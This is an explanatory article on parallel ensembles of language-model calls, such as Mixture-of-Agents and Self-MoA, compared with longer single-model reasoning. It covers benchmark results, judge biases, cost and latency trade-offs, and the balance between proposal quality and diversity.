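# Parallel ensembles of language model calls compared with longer single-model reasoning: performance and cost

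## What is a proposer-aggregator ensemble, and what is it compared with?

A proposer-aggregator ensemble is a program that puts one question to a language model several times, or to several models at once, and then has a model combine the replies into a single answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) named the two roles in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*. A proposer is a model call that produces one candidate answer, and an aggregator is a call that reads the candidates and writes or chooses the final answer. The ensemble needs no training, but it uses several calls where an ordinary user makes one. It should therefore be compared with what the same money would otherwise buy, usually a single run that reasons for longer or one call to a stronger model.

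### Calls, tokens and temperature

In a model call, a program sends the model a text, called the prompt, and the model returns a reply. Models handle text in tokens, which are pieces about the length of a short word, and write the reply one token at a time, each depending on all the text before it. Providers bill by the token. The amount of text a call can take in is limited by the model's context window, which Anthropic's *Glossary* likens to a working memory. Separate calls share no information, so if a second call is to build on the first, the program has to paste the first reply into the second prompt.

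The same prompt gives different answers because the software picks each token partly at random. The model computes a score z for every possible next token, and the chance of picking that token is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Near T = 0, the software almost always picks the highest-scoring token ("greedy decoding"). At higher temperatures, it picks less likely tokens more often. One different token early on can change the rest of a solution, and asking one model the same question five times is only useful because of this variation. Much of the ensemble research used temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7, but some recent models no longer let users set the temperature. An error message in the developer-forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* shows OpenAI's interface rejecting any value but the default of 1, and according to OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many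 models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting. Repeated calls to these models still give varied answers, but the experimenter cannot adjust how much they vary.

### Chain of thought and reasoning models

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got large models to produce one by putting eight worked examples in the prompt. The largest models they tried more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems. To test whether extra tokens were enough by themselves, they had the model write a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, and accuracy stayed about the same as without a chain of thought. Extra tokens help when they contain some of the reasoning, so two methods that use the same number of tokens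 may not benefit equally from them.

One of their examples can serve as a test question: how many keystrokes does it take to type the numbers from 1 to 500? There are 9 one-digit numbers, 90 two-digit numbers and 401 three-digit numbers, so the answer is 9 + 180 + 1,203 = 1,392. An easy mistake is to count 500 − 100 = 400 three-digit numbers, which gives 1,389.

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. The model attempts each training question many times, a program checks the final answers, and the training makes the successful attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes R1-Zero, a model made by applying only this kind of training to a base model. Its chains of thought grew steadily longer, though the training did not reward length, and its single-attempt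 score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added further training stages to fix this before releasing R1.

An instruction-following model, by contrast, carries out the request directly, in the format the user wants. Reasoning and instruction-following models now often share one set of weights. OpenAI's API documentation, for example, lists "none" as the lowest reasoning-effort setting, so "reasoning" can refer to a mode of a model as well as a type of model.

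### Ways to spend more on one question

The simplest alternative is to let a single call reason for longer. After reaching a result of 1,389, the model may write "wait", recount the numbers from 100 to 500, and find 401 of them. R1-Zero learned to do this during training, when its use of "wait" suddenly increased.

Repeated revision spreads similar work over several calls. In the version that Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) call reflection in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*, one call solves the problem, and a reviser then critiques the solution and writes a corrected version. A reviser shown the answer 1,389 may wrongly accept it. Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* that simply asking a model to try again can lose useful partial results and repeat old mistakes. Both methods use sequential compute, which means tokens spent on one attempt that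 builds on itself. The methods that follow use parallel compute, which means tokens spent on independent attempts at the same time.

A majority vote, also called self-consistency, samples several answers and returns the most common one. If five calls give 1,392 three times and 1,389 twice, the vote returns 1,392. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. With 40 samples per question, it raised the accuracy of the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to its own solution produced about the same accuracy (74.1%), because those probabilities hardly separated right solutions from wrong ones. Voting requires answers that a program can match, so it cannot merge five essays. And if 1,392 is correct but the model returns 1,389 more often,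 extra samples make 1,389 more likely to win.

Best-of-n samples n solutions, uses a scorer to rate each one, and returns the one with the highest score. A good scorer can select the correct answer, 1,392, even when only one call in five found it. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a second model to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. Using it to pick from 100 samples helped about as much as making the original model 30 times larger. With their 6-billion-parameter model, however, accuracy fell beyond 400 samples. A larger pool contains more wrong solutions that the scorer rates highly.

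Coverage, or pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, which is the accuracy any such method could achieve with perfect judgement. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, estimate it by drawing N samples, counting the c correct ones, and computing 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If three of five samples are correct, two drawn from the five include a correct one with probability 1 − 1/10, or 90%. Coverage can rise substantially while the accuracy of the final answer barely improves. On the MATH benchmark of competition problems, going from 100 to 10,000 samples of Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the largest accuracy gain from voting or a reward model was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Raising coverage can also take many samples. A question that the model gets right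 once in a hundred attempts needs 100 samples for a 63% chance of at least one correct answer. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) attributes the plateau of parallel methods to such questions, because once the easy problems are solved, each additional one often takes exponentially more computation.

An aggregator is meant to narrow the gap between coverage and the accuracy of the delivered answer. It receives all five solutions in its prompt and writes a sixth. It can find the line where the solutions differ, 400 against 401, and check it. In principle it can also build a right answer from two wrong ones, taking the count of 401 from a solution that added incorrectly and the correct addition from a solution that counted 400. A vote or a scorer cannot do that, because each returns one of the candidates unchanged. But the aggregator can also copy the majority's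 mistake or add a new one.

The remaining option is to ask a stronger model once. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared a small model that used extra sampling or revision with a model about 14 times larger, holding the total number of arithmetic operations equal. The small model often did better on easy and intermediate questions. On the hardest questions, extra attempts helped very little and the larger model did better.

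### From votes to aggregators

Self-consistency drew all its samples from one model and kept only the final answers. *LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) started from the observation that, of eleven open models answering 5,000 instructions, even the best, Vicuna, ranked first on only 21.22% of them. The system compared the eleven answers in pairs, ranked them, and passed the top three to a 3-billion-parameter model trained to fuse them into a new text. A year later, Mixture-of-Agents (MoA) replaced this fusion model with an ordinary chat model prompted to merge the answers, and added layers of models that could each rewrite the answers of the layer before. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) then distinguished Mixed-MoA, which combines proposals from different models, from Self-MoA, which combines repeated samples from one.

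The single-model alternative changed in September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the first of the reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. On that year's AIME, the instruction-following GPT-4o scored 9.3% with one sample and 13.4% with a vote over 64, while o1 scored 74.4% with one sample. Voting also helped reasoning models, raising o1 to 83.3% with 64 samples and R1-Zero to 86.7% with 16. But the early ensemble papers used models that answered more or less immediately as their baselines, so we can infer little from their margins about how an ensemble compares with a long chain of thought.

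### Neighbouring designs

Mixture-of-Agents (MoA) takes its name from the mixture-of-experts layer, but the two are different. A mixture-of-experts layer is part of one network, and a small gating component in it weights the numerical outputs of several subnetworks and adds them. The user therefore gets an answer from a single call. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the six models in the original MoA, uses these layers.

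Routing sends each question to the model that seems best suited to it. Only that model answers, so there is nothing to combine and no second answer to correct the first if the wrong model was chosen.

Debate is closer to a proposer-aggregator ensemble. Several calls answer, read one another's answers and revise their own over some rounds, much as the layers of an MoA do, but each debater keeps a separate answer until a judge or a vote count determines the final one. The term "aggregator" is not used consistently. In the interactive debate that Li and colleagues evaluate, the aggregator returns the most frequent answer, so it is a majority vote.

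Every proposer in an ensemble gets the whole question, so one failed proposal does little harm if the others are sound. A team that divides a job gives each member different work. In a plan-and-execute pair, for example, one call writes the plan and another carries it out, so a bad plan probably leads to a bad result.

### Three fair comparisons

Whether an ensemble beats a single run depends heavily on what the experimenter holds equal. Suppose five proposers each write 200 tokens on the keystroke question and an aggregator then writes 200 more. The total token budget counts everything generated across all calls, which is 1,200 tokens. The sequential token budget counts only the longest path from question to answer, which is 400 tokens because the proposers run in parallel. A single chain of thought can therefore use 1,200 tokens if the experimenter matches total budgets, but only 400 if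 the experimenter matches sequential budgets.

The totals also depend on which tokens are counted. Madaan and colleagues count the tokens that each call reads as well as those it writes. With a 20-token question, the example then comes to 2,320 tokens, because the aggregator has to read all five solutions. Counting only the generated messages omits that reading and understates the ensemble's token use.

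Equal spending is a separate comparison because prices per token differ between models. Brown and colleagues compared models on cost, at 2024 prices, using 300 real software bugs. Five attempts per bug with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.62% of the bugs for a total of $10.80. One attempt per bug solved 24.00% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.70% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The DeepSeek figure is coverage, which counts a bug as solved if any of the five attempts passed the tests. Someone without such tests would still have to find the right attempt.

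Comparing methods at equal waiting time instead of equal token count can change which one performs better. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 500 competition problems. One long chain needed about one-ninth as many tokens as a majority vote to reach a given accuracy, but the vote reached it 1.6 times faster. To produce each token, the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory, which takes most of the time, so advancing 16 solutions by one token each takes hardly longer than advancing one. This advantage depends on spare capacity. The batches in this test were small, and on a server already busy with other requests, the extra branches would compete for the processor.

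## How does Mixture-of-Agents work, and what did its authors find?

Wang and colleagues released Mixture-of-Agents (MoA) in June 2024, three months before o1, and presented a revised version at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. All five researchers worked at Together AI, a company that sells access to open models (those whose weights anyone can download). In their best-known result, a combination of six open models outscored GPT-4o on a benchmark that GPT-4o had led.

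### The algorithm

An MoA has l layers with n model calls in each. Write A(i,j) for the j-th model in layer i, and x₁ for the user's prompt. Layer i reads a text xᵢ and produces a text yᵢ, which becomes the input of the next layer:

yᵢ = ⊕ⱼ [A(i,j)(xᵢ)] + x₁, with j running from 1 to n, and xᵢ₊₁ = yᵢ

Both ⊕ and + stand for operations on text. Every model in the layer answers xᵢ, ⊕ puts the n answers under a fixed instruction, and "+ x₁" attaches the user's original prompt. A model in layer 3 therefore receives the original prompt and the answers from layer 2, but nothing from layer 1 unless layer 2's answers include it.

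Models in the first layer only propose answers. Each model in a middle layer merges the answers it reads and passes the result to the next layer as a new proposal. The last layer needs only one model because its output goes to the user, who wants one reply. With six models in every layer but the last, three layers take 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 calls, and two layers take 7.

Wang and colleagues call the fixed instruction the Aggregate-and-Synthesize prompt. In it, they tell the aggregator to combine the responses into "a single, high-quality response" that is refined, accurate, comprehensive and well structured. They warn it that some of the information may be biased or incorrect, and tell it not to simply replicate the answers. They then list the answers by number, without naming the models, so the aggregator cannot favor a model for its reputation. They do not ask it to count how many answers agree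 or to work out the question for itself first.

Together AI still distributes this prompt unchanged in its developer guide, *Together mixture of agents (MoA)*, which now pairs it with 2026 models such as Kimi K3. The guide's three-layer program puts the instruction and the numbered answers in the system message, the part of a prompt reserved for standing instructions, and then gives the user's question. The shorter two-layer program omits the question from the final call, so the aggregator has to infer it from the answers. This version differs slightly from the published method and probably performs worse.

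### One question through two layers

A case from the paper serves as a small two-layer example. A user writes, "I want to talk about 'Smooth', a song by Rob Thomas." Six models each receive only this sentence. Llama-3-70B-Instruct's response describes the song as a collaboration between Thomas, the singer of Matchbox Twenty, and the guitarist Santana. The response from Qwen1.5-110B-Chat describes a blend of rock, pop and Latin music, and the one from WizardLM-2-8x22B includes the song's 12 weeks at the top of the Billboard Hot 100.

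The program pastes all six replies under the instruction, adds the user's sentence, and sends the result to Qwen1.5-110B-Chat in a new call. The new reply starts by correcting the user with the fact about the collaboration from Llama's reply. It also keeps the description of the style and adds the chart record from WizardLM's reply.

A GPT-4 judge gave this merged reply a 0.99 probability of being better than a reference answer. Qwen's own first reply had scored 0.35 and Llama's 0.00, but WizardLM's had also scored 0.99, so picking the best proposal would have done just as well. Merging improved the score more in another of the paper's cases, the question "How do you become an author?". The best of the six proposals scored 0.16. The merged reply, a twelve-point list with items from at least three of them, scored 0.33, which still made the reference answer about twice as likely to be the better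 one.

### Results on judge-scored benchmarks

The six models were Qwen1.5-110B-Chat and Qwen1.5-72B-Chat from Alibaba, WizardLM-2-8x22B from Microsoft, Llama-3-70B-Instruct from Meta, Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct from Mistral, and dbrx-instruct from Databricks. The default MoA had three layers, with all six models in each of the first two and Qwen1.5-110B as the final aggregator. A cheaper version, MoA-Lite, had two layers and used Qwen1.5-72B as the final aggregator. Another variant kept the three layers but used GPT-4o as the final aggregator.

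The main benchmark was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions. For each one, a GPT-4 judge compares the system's answer with an answer from a late-2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo and outputs the probability that the system's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities over all instructions.

The judge tends to favour longer answers, so Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) added a correction in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the sum of three terms, for the model, the difficulty of the instruction, and length. The length term is φ · tanh(Δ/σ), where Δ is the difference in length between the two answers and σ is its standard deviation. Setting this term to zero gives the length-controlled (LC) win rate, an estimate of how often the judge would prefer the system if both answers were equally long.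 They tested the correction by prompting the reference model to be either concise or detailed. Its raw win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its LC win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

Wang and colleagues report these scores:

| System | AlpacaEval 2.0, LC | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoA ending with GPT-4o | 65.7% | 78.7% | 90.3% | 9.40 |
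| MoA, open models only | 65.1% | 59.8% | 77.4% | 9.25 |
| MoA-Lite | 59.3% | 57.0% | 71.3% | 9.18 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 51.3% | 79.2% | 9.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 55.0% | 46.1% | 82.0% | 9.31 |
| WizardLM-2-8x22B | 51.3% | 62.3% | 71.3% | 8.78 |
| Qwen1.5-110B-Chat | 43.9% | 33.8% | 56.4% | 8.96 |

The open-model MoA beat GPT-4o by 7.6 points on AlpacaEval, although its final aggregator, Qwen1.5-110B, scored only 43.9% alone. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers in two-turn conversations, the open-model MoA led GPT-4o by only 0.06, less than the 0.10 standard deviation across the three MoA runs, and GPT-4 Turbo scored higher than both. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries, the open-model MoA scored below both GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. The abstract lists Arena-Hard among the benchmarks on which MoA surpassed GPT-4o, but only the variant that includes GPT-4o did so on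 Arena-Hard.

Length does not seem to explain the headline score. Correcting for length raised the open-model MoA from 59.8% to 65.1%, as normally happens when a system's answers are shorter than the reference answers. It lowered the variant ending with GPT-4o from 78.7% to 65.7%, removing almost all of its advantage over the open-model version. But other evidence suggests that merging makes answers longer. On FLASK, a benchmark that rates twelve skills, MoA did better than GPT-4o on correctness, factuality, completeness and two other skills, but did poorly on conciseness. The June 2024 text described the outputs as "marginally" more verbose, which the ICLR text changed to "moderately".

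### How much a judge's preference can establish

The paper defends the LC win rate by citing its 0.98 correlation with human evaluations. That figure, from Dubois and colleagues, is a rank correlation over 38 models with Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers. It is good evidence that the metric ranks ordinary models roughly as users would, but weaker evidence about a system that edits six answers into one, which could score well with the judge in ways that single models rarely do. Style also affects the human votes. *Does style matter?* (2024), from LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena, found that controlling for length and formatting changed the Arena's ranking.

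The judge is much less reliable on individual comparisons than a correlation of 0.98 might suggest. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, an early GPT-4 judge agreed with the majority of human raters 69% of the time, compared with 66% for a single human rater and 62% for a rule that always picked the longer answer. Averaging over 805 instructions evens out random errors but not a shared bias, and the LC correction removes only the bias towards length. Dubois and colleagues write that the remaining biases include preferences for lists and for the judge's own outputs, although the five models they checked kept the same order when Claude 3 Opus or Mistral Large was the judge. Tatsu Lab's *alpaca-eval*, the documentation for the benchmark's software, warns that judges may favour style over factuality and that the instructions may not represent advanced use.

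Later scores confirmed that developers could raise the metric without making a better model. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, got an LC win rate of 86.5% by giving the same uninformative reply to every instruction. That was deliberate cheating, but an ordinary entry is almost as strong evidence. Li and colleagues list a fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma model at 76.7%, nineteen points above GPT-4o. The official leaderboard has not changed since December 2024, so it has no scores for current models.

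MoA's gains were smaller on questions with known answers, which can be scored without a judge. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues compare a two-layer ensemble with its six members on four benchmarks of this kind. The ensemble scored 76.7% on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of multi-step reasoning tasks, against 74.6% for the best single member. The scores were 82.7% and 79.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge; 84.4% and 83.5% on commonsense questions; and 57.0% and 54.4% on MATH. These gains are about one to three points, while on AlpacaEval two layers ending with Qwen1.5-110B beat the best member by ten. Accuracy and win rate are different measures, but the contrast suggests that the judge was rewarding something in the merged answers besides correctness.

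On MATH, Mixtral solved 28.2% of the problems alone and 53.4% after reading the six proposals, but WizardLM, one of the proposers, scored 54.4% without any help. Llama-3-70B achieved the best result, rising from 45.6% to 58.4% before slipping to 57.8% with a third layer. For problems with one checkable answer, the obvious alternative is a majority vote over the same six answers, which needs no aggregator call. The appendix doesn't include that comparison, so we can't tell from the table whether the extra call was worthwhile.

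### Which parts of the design matter

To test whether writing a new answer is better than choosing one, Wang and colleagues had Qwen1.5-110B pick the best of the six proposals, using nearly the same prompt as the AlpacaEval judge. This ranker scored well below MoA, but the experiment tested only one model as the selector, and a better one might narrow the gap. The merged answers shared more phrases with the proposals that the judge preferred, though the correlation was weak (below 0.3). They overlapped most with the proposal from Qwen1.5-110B, which was also the aggregator, so it may partly have favoured its own phrasing.

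Adding proposers raised the LC win rate, mostly in going from one to two. With Qwen1.5-110B as aggregator and two layers, the rate was 47.8% with one proposer, 58.8% with two different models, 58.0% with three and 61.3% with six. The paper describes this as a monotonic increase, although the rate fell slightly from two models to three. Together AI's blog announcement, *Together MoA* (2024), gives 58.8% for both two and three models. The 0.8-point difference is close to the variation between repeated runs.

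Wang and colleagues then compared six different models with six samples from a single model. The six models scored 61.3% and the single model scored 56.7%. They concluded that diversity helps, but their table of roles weakens that conclusion. It gives each model's LC win rate as the aggregator of all six models' proposals, and as the only proposer, when it was sampled six times and Qwen1.5-110B aggregated the samples. The solo scores in the first column are also from Wang and colleagues, except dbrx's, which comes from Li and colleagues.

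| Model | Alone | As aggregator | As only proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-110B-Chat | 43.9% | 61.3% | 56.7% |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 36.6% | 59.3% | 53.3% |
| WizardLM-2-8x22B | 51.3% | 52.9% | 63.8% |
| Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct | 30.9% | 48.4% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4% | 45.0% | 60.6% |
| dbrx-instruct | 25.4% | 41.5% | 55.1% |

The 56.7% in the diversity comparison matches the result for Qwen1.5-110B. Six samples from WizardLM scored 63.8%, higher than the mixture of all six models, so whether mixing helped depended on which model supplied the repeated samples. Li and colleagues later based their argument for Self-MoA on this point.

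The table also shows that answering well and merging well are different abilities. WizardLM was the best model alone and the best proposer, but as an aggregator it scored only 52.9%, far behind both Qwen models. The paper calls Llama-3 versatile in both roles, yet only dbrx was a worse aggregator. The ensemble's score varied by about 20 points depending on the aggregator and about 10 depending on the proposer. In the paper's regressions, each extra point of a model's solo win rate was associated with 0.59 more points for the ensemble when the model aggregated and 0.28 more when it proposed. Six models are too few to rely on the exact slopes, but an experiment with GPT-4o also suggests that the aggregator matters more. Replacing dbrx with GPT-4o among the proposers of MoA-Lite raised its Arena-Hard score from 71.3% to 73.1%, while the three-layer MoA scored 90.3% with GPT-4o as its final aggregator,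 compared with 77.4% with Qwen.

Adding layers brought diminishing returns. A third layer raised the default system from 61.3% to 65.1% on AlpacaEval but required six more calls. Gemma-2-9B alone had an LC win rate of 48.5%. An ensemble of four models with at most 9 billion parameters each, with Gemma-2-9B as the aggregator, reached 56.5% with two layers and 56.8% with three.

Wang and colleagues also ran an automatic search for the best set of six proposers. It dropped Mixtral and dbrx, kept WizardLM and the two Qwen models, and filled the remaining places with three samples from Llama-3. This set scored 62.0%, against 61.3% for the original six with the same aggregator. The small gain is doubtful because 50 of the 100 questions used in the search came from AlpacaEval itself, but replacing two weak models with repeats of a better one evidently did not lower the score.

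### Does reading other answers make a model better?

Wang and colleagues use "collaborativeness" to mean a model's tendency to write better answers when it can read other models' answers, even if those models are weaker. In their experiments, all six models scored higher as aggregators than alone. However, five of them read proposals that included answers from the stronger WizardLM, so they could have improved just by borrowing from it. WizardLM gained 1.6 points with no stronger model to borrow from.

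The column of proposers supports the claim better. Qwen1.5-110B scored 43.9% alone and 55.1% when given six answers from dbrx, which scored 25.4%. GPT-4o rose from 57.5% to 65.7% as the final aggregator of answers from weaker models. So weak proposals can help a good aggregator, at least when GPT-4 is the judge. They might contribute facts that the aggregator would have left out. They might also just make the answer look more complete, which is an explicit instruction in the prompt and which a judge may reward whether or not the additions are correct.

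Most of the gain came from having several drafts to work from, whoever wrote them, so the name "collaborativeness" is slightly misleading. Qwen1.5-110B's score rose from 43.9% to 47.8% when it rewrote a single draft of its own, and to 56.7% when it had six of its own drafts. That larger gain was about three-quarters of what it gained from the drafts of six different models.

The default MoA generates thirteen answers for each question, while the models it is compared with generate one. Wang and colleagues did not test whether a single model could do as well if it used the same number of tokens to plan, draft and revise by itself. Chat models of early 2024 might not have used the extra tokens well, but a reasoning model probably would. Wang and colleagues did compare systems by price and estimated computation, and found that MoA-Lite cost about as much as GPT-4o at May 2024 prices. They also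 tested MoA against two debate methods at similar cost. With one round of aggregation, MoA scored 61.3%, against 53.5% and 47.6% for the debate methods, which were designed for questions with short, definite answers and had to be adapted for chat.

About a year after the original paper, Together AI named high computational cost and a complicated architecture as the two main obstacles to using MoA in practice. It therefore used the ensemble to generate training data. In *Improving Model Alignment Through Collective Intelligence of Open-Source Models* (2025), training on this data raised LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct from 22.3% to 57.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 19.5% to 48.3% on Arena-Hard. The trained model needs only one call per question. Agent software documented in Nous Research's *Mixture of Agents* still uses a modified ensemble, in which the other models supply analysis once per user turn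 by default, and the aggregator writes the reply and operates the tools.

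## Is it better to mix different models or to sample one model repeatedly?

Wang and colleagues built their ensemble, MoA, from six different models because they expected variety to improve the final answer. In February 2025, Li and colleagues tested a version called Self-MoA, which kept the same prompt and number of calls but took every proposal from the strongest single model. Self-MoA did better than the mixture on most of their tests. Li and colleagues published the work in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. By then, several other groups had measured how often different models make the same mistakes.

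### Six samples from one model against six models

On AlpacaEval 2.0, Mixed-MoA and Self-MoA both used two layers, seven calls and Qwen1.5-110B as the aggregator. Mixed-MoA used one proposal from each of the original MoA's six models and had a length-controlled win rate of 59.1%. Self-MoA used six samples from WizardLM-2-8x22B and reached 65.7%, about the same as the original MoA with three layers and thirteen calls. The difference was much smaller on MT-Bench, where Self-MoA scored 9.13 and Mixed-MoA 9.06.

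Wang and colleagues had found that mixing models worked better, but they did not name the single model they sampled, and Li and colleagues suspected that it was a weaker one. A table in the original paper that scores models by role supports this suspicion. The unnamed model's score matches the table's score for Qwen1.5-110B, and WizardLM in the same role beat the mixture. Self-MoA's lead over the mixture was 6.6 points in Li and colleagues' runs but only 2.5 in Wang and colleagues' data.

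To get this advantage, the user has to know which model is best. In the original data, five of the six models did worse as the only proposer than the mixture did. The six averaged 57.4%, against 61.3% for the mixture, so someone who picked a model at random would on average have done better with the mixture. Li and colleagues could pick WizardLM because AlpacaEval had already ranked the candidates.

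The winning Self-MoA also used two models, with WizardLM writing the proposals and Qwen merging them. The experiment tested mixing among the proposers, which is a separate choice from using a different model to merge. Li and colleagues also tested Self-MoA with one model in both roles, using each of two fine-tuned Gemma models that led AlpacaEval at the time. Merging four samples raised one model's score from 76.7% to 78.5% and the other's from 72.4% to 75.0%.

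### Three specialists and thirteen mixtures

Mixing should have a better chance when each model is good at something different. Li and colleagues therefore tested three small models: Qwen2-7B-Instruct for general knowledge, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite-Instruct for code and Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct for mathematics. They used a corrected subset of MMLU, MATH, and CRUX, which asks for the input or output of 800 short Python functions. They tried thirteen ways of dividing each ensemble's six proposals among the models. Qwen2-7B was the aggregator in every row of this table except the last.

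| System | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model for the task, one call | 66.16% | 49.51% | 69.57% |
| Best of the 13 mixtures for the task | 68.90% | 47.00% | 67.62% |
| Self-MoA, best model for the task as proposer | 69.01% | 50.75% | 68.42% |
| Self-MoA, best model for the task in both roles | 69.01% | 52.62% | 69.80% |

Self-MoA beat every mixture on every benchmark, although its margin over the best mixture on MMLU was only 0.11 points. On CRUX and MATH, even the best mixture scored lower than one call to the specialist model. The MATH results give little reason to use any of these ensembles, since Self-MoA with the mathematics model in both roles gained 0.23 points over a single call. That ensemble merged only three shortened proposals because the mathematics model accepted at most 4,096 tokens.

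Li and colleagues call the task-specific choice of model "TaskBest", and it assumes that the type of each question is known. In their headline result, this version of Self-MoA beats the best single mixture used for every task by an average of 3.8 points across the three benchmarks. If the mixture can also change with the task, its average rises to 61.2%, compared with 62.7% for Self-MoA with the same aggregator, which reduces Self-MoA's advantage to 1.5 points.

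### Quality and diversity

Li and colleagues explain these results as a trade-off. Adding a different model makes the proposals more varied, but if that model is weaker, it also lowers their average quality. To find out which matters more, they combined the mixtures with five sampling temperatures from 0.5 to 1.2, which gave about 70 sets of proposals for each benchmark. They then fitted a linear regression:

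t = α·q + β·d + γ

Here t is the accuracy of the ensemble, q is the average accuracy of its six proposers, d is the diversity of their answers, and γ is a constant.

They measured diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates how many different answers a set effectively contains. The calculation starts with an n × n matrix K holding the similarity of every pair of answers, with 1 for identical answers and 0 for unrelated ones. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, the score is

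VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

Six identical answers score 1, and six unrelated answers score 6. Two groups of three identical answers score 2 if the groups have nothing in common. The value of d is the average score over the questions in a benchmark.

| Benchmark | α (quality) | β (diversity) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.56 | 1.84 | 0.77 |
| CRUX | 4.55 | 1.42 | 0.69 |
| MATH | 4.72 | 2.84 | 0.76 |

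Quality (q) and diversity (d) were rescaled before fitting to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so their coefficients are comparable. On MATH, proposals one standard deviation higher in quality gave an ensemble accuracy about 4.7 points higher at equal diversity, while one standard deviation more diversity gave 2.8 points at equal quality. Both helped on every benchmark, and quality always helped more. Together, they account for roughly 70% to 77% of the variation in ensemble accuracy.

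These coefficients depend on the models in the experiment. On CRUX the three specialists ranged from 27.9% to 49.5%, so one standard deviation of quality was a large difference. Among models of nearly equal ability it would be a small one, and diversity might well matter more. The Vendi score also measures how different the answers are as text, and six solutions in different words can all contain the same error, in which case the variety is of little use to the aggregator.

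The simple average may also be the wrong measure of quality. When Li and colleagues gave more weight to the best proposers, R² on MMLU rose from 0.77 to as much as 0.90, which suggests that the aggregator relied more on the good proposals than on the bad ones. The same change lowered R² on MATH, and they suspect this is because Qwen2-7B was too weak at mathematics to recognise the better solutions.

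### When a second model helped

Li and colleagues looked for conditions that would favour mixing. They combined MMLU, CRUX and MATH in equal parts into one task, without telling the ensemble which benchmark each question came from. DeepSeek-Coder was the best single model for this task, and six samples from it (Self-MoA) gave an average score of 59.69%. Three samples from DeepSeek-Coder and three from the mathematics model gave 60.04%. The 0.35-point lead is equivalent to about eight CRUX questions, and only two of the thirteen mixtures beat Self-MoA. When they reweighted the benchmarks so that CRUX counted for less, the lead grew to 0.7 points.

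They also tried two models of similar quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 66.40% on MMLU and Qwen2-7B scored 66.16%. With Qwen as the aggregator, six Qwen proposals gave 69.01%, three from each model gave 70.73%, and six Llama proposals gave 71.27%. The mixture did better than the average of the two single-model ensembles but worse than the better one. Llama's proposals helped more even though the two models were about equally accurate, perhaps because the Qwen aggregator could already produce Qwen's answers itself.

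The largest gain from a second model came from adding it late, in a version called Self-MoA-Seq. Li and colleagues designed this version for aggregators that cannot fit many proposals into their context window, so it merges the samples a few at a time. The aggregator's prompt has six places. At each step, three hold copies of the current merged answer and three hold new samples, and the aggregator's output becomes the merged answer for the next step. Repeating the merged answer biases the aggregator towards keeping it. With 6 to 30 samples, merging in steps worked as well as reading all the samples at once or slightly better, although extra samples sometimes lowered accuracy in both versions.

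After merging 30 Qwen samples on MMLU in this way, Li and colleagues added samples from either Llama-3.1-8B or DeepSeek-Coder. Adding Llama samples raised accuracy by around 2 points. Adding samples from DeepSeek-Coder, which is about 5 points weaker than Qwen on MMLU, lowered it by more than 1.5. Li and colleagues attribute the Llama gain to diversity, but it may come from Llama's proposals being better for this aggregator. In the ordinary ensemble, replacing half of the Qwen proposals with Llama's had gained 1.7 points, and replacing all of them had gained more. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a run with 30 Llama samples.

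### Choosing proposals by consistency, and models by question

If variety helps on some tasks and harms on others, a program could adjust it. Abdulaal, Jin and colleagues took this approach in *Balancing Act* (ICLR 2025). They collected proposals from the six original models and discarded the two that differed most from the rest. To find those two, they converted each proposal into a vector that represents its meaning, measured the spread of the six vectors, and checked how much it changed when they left out each one in turn.

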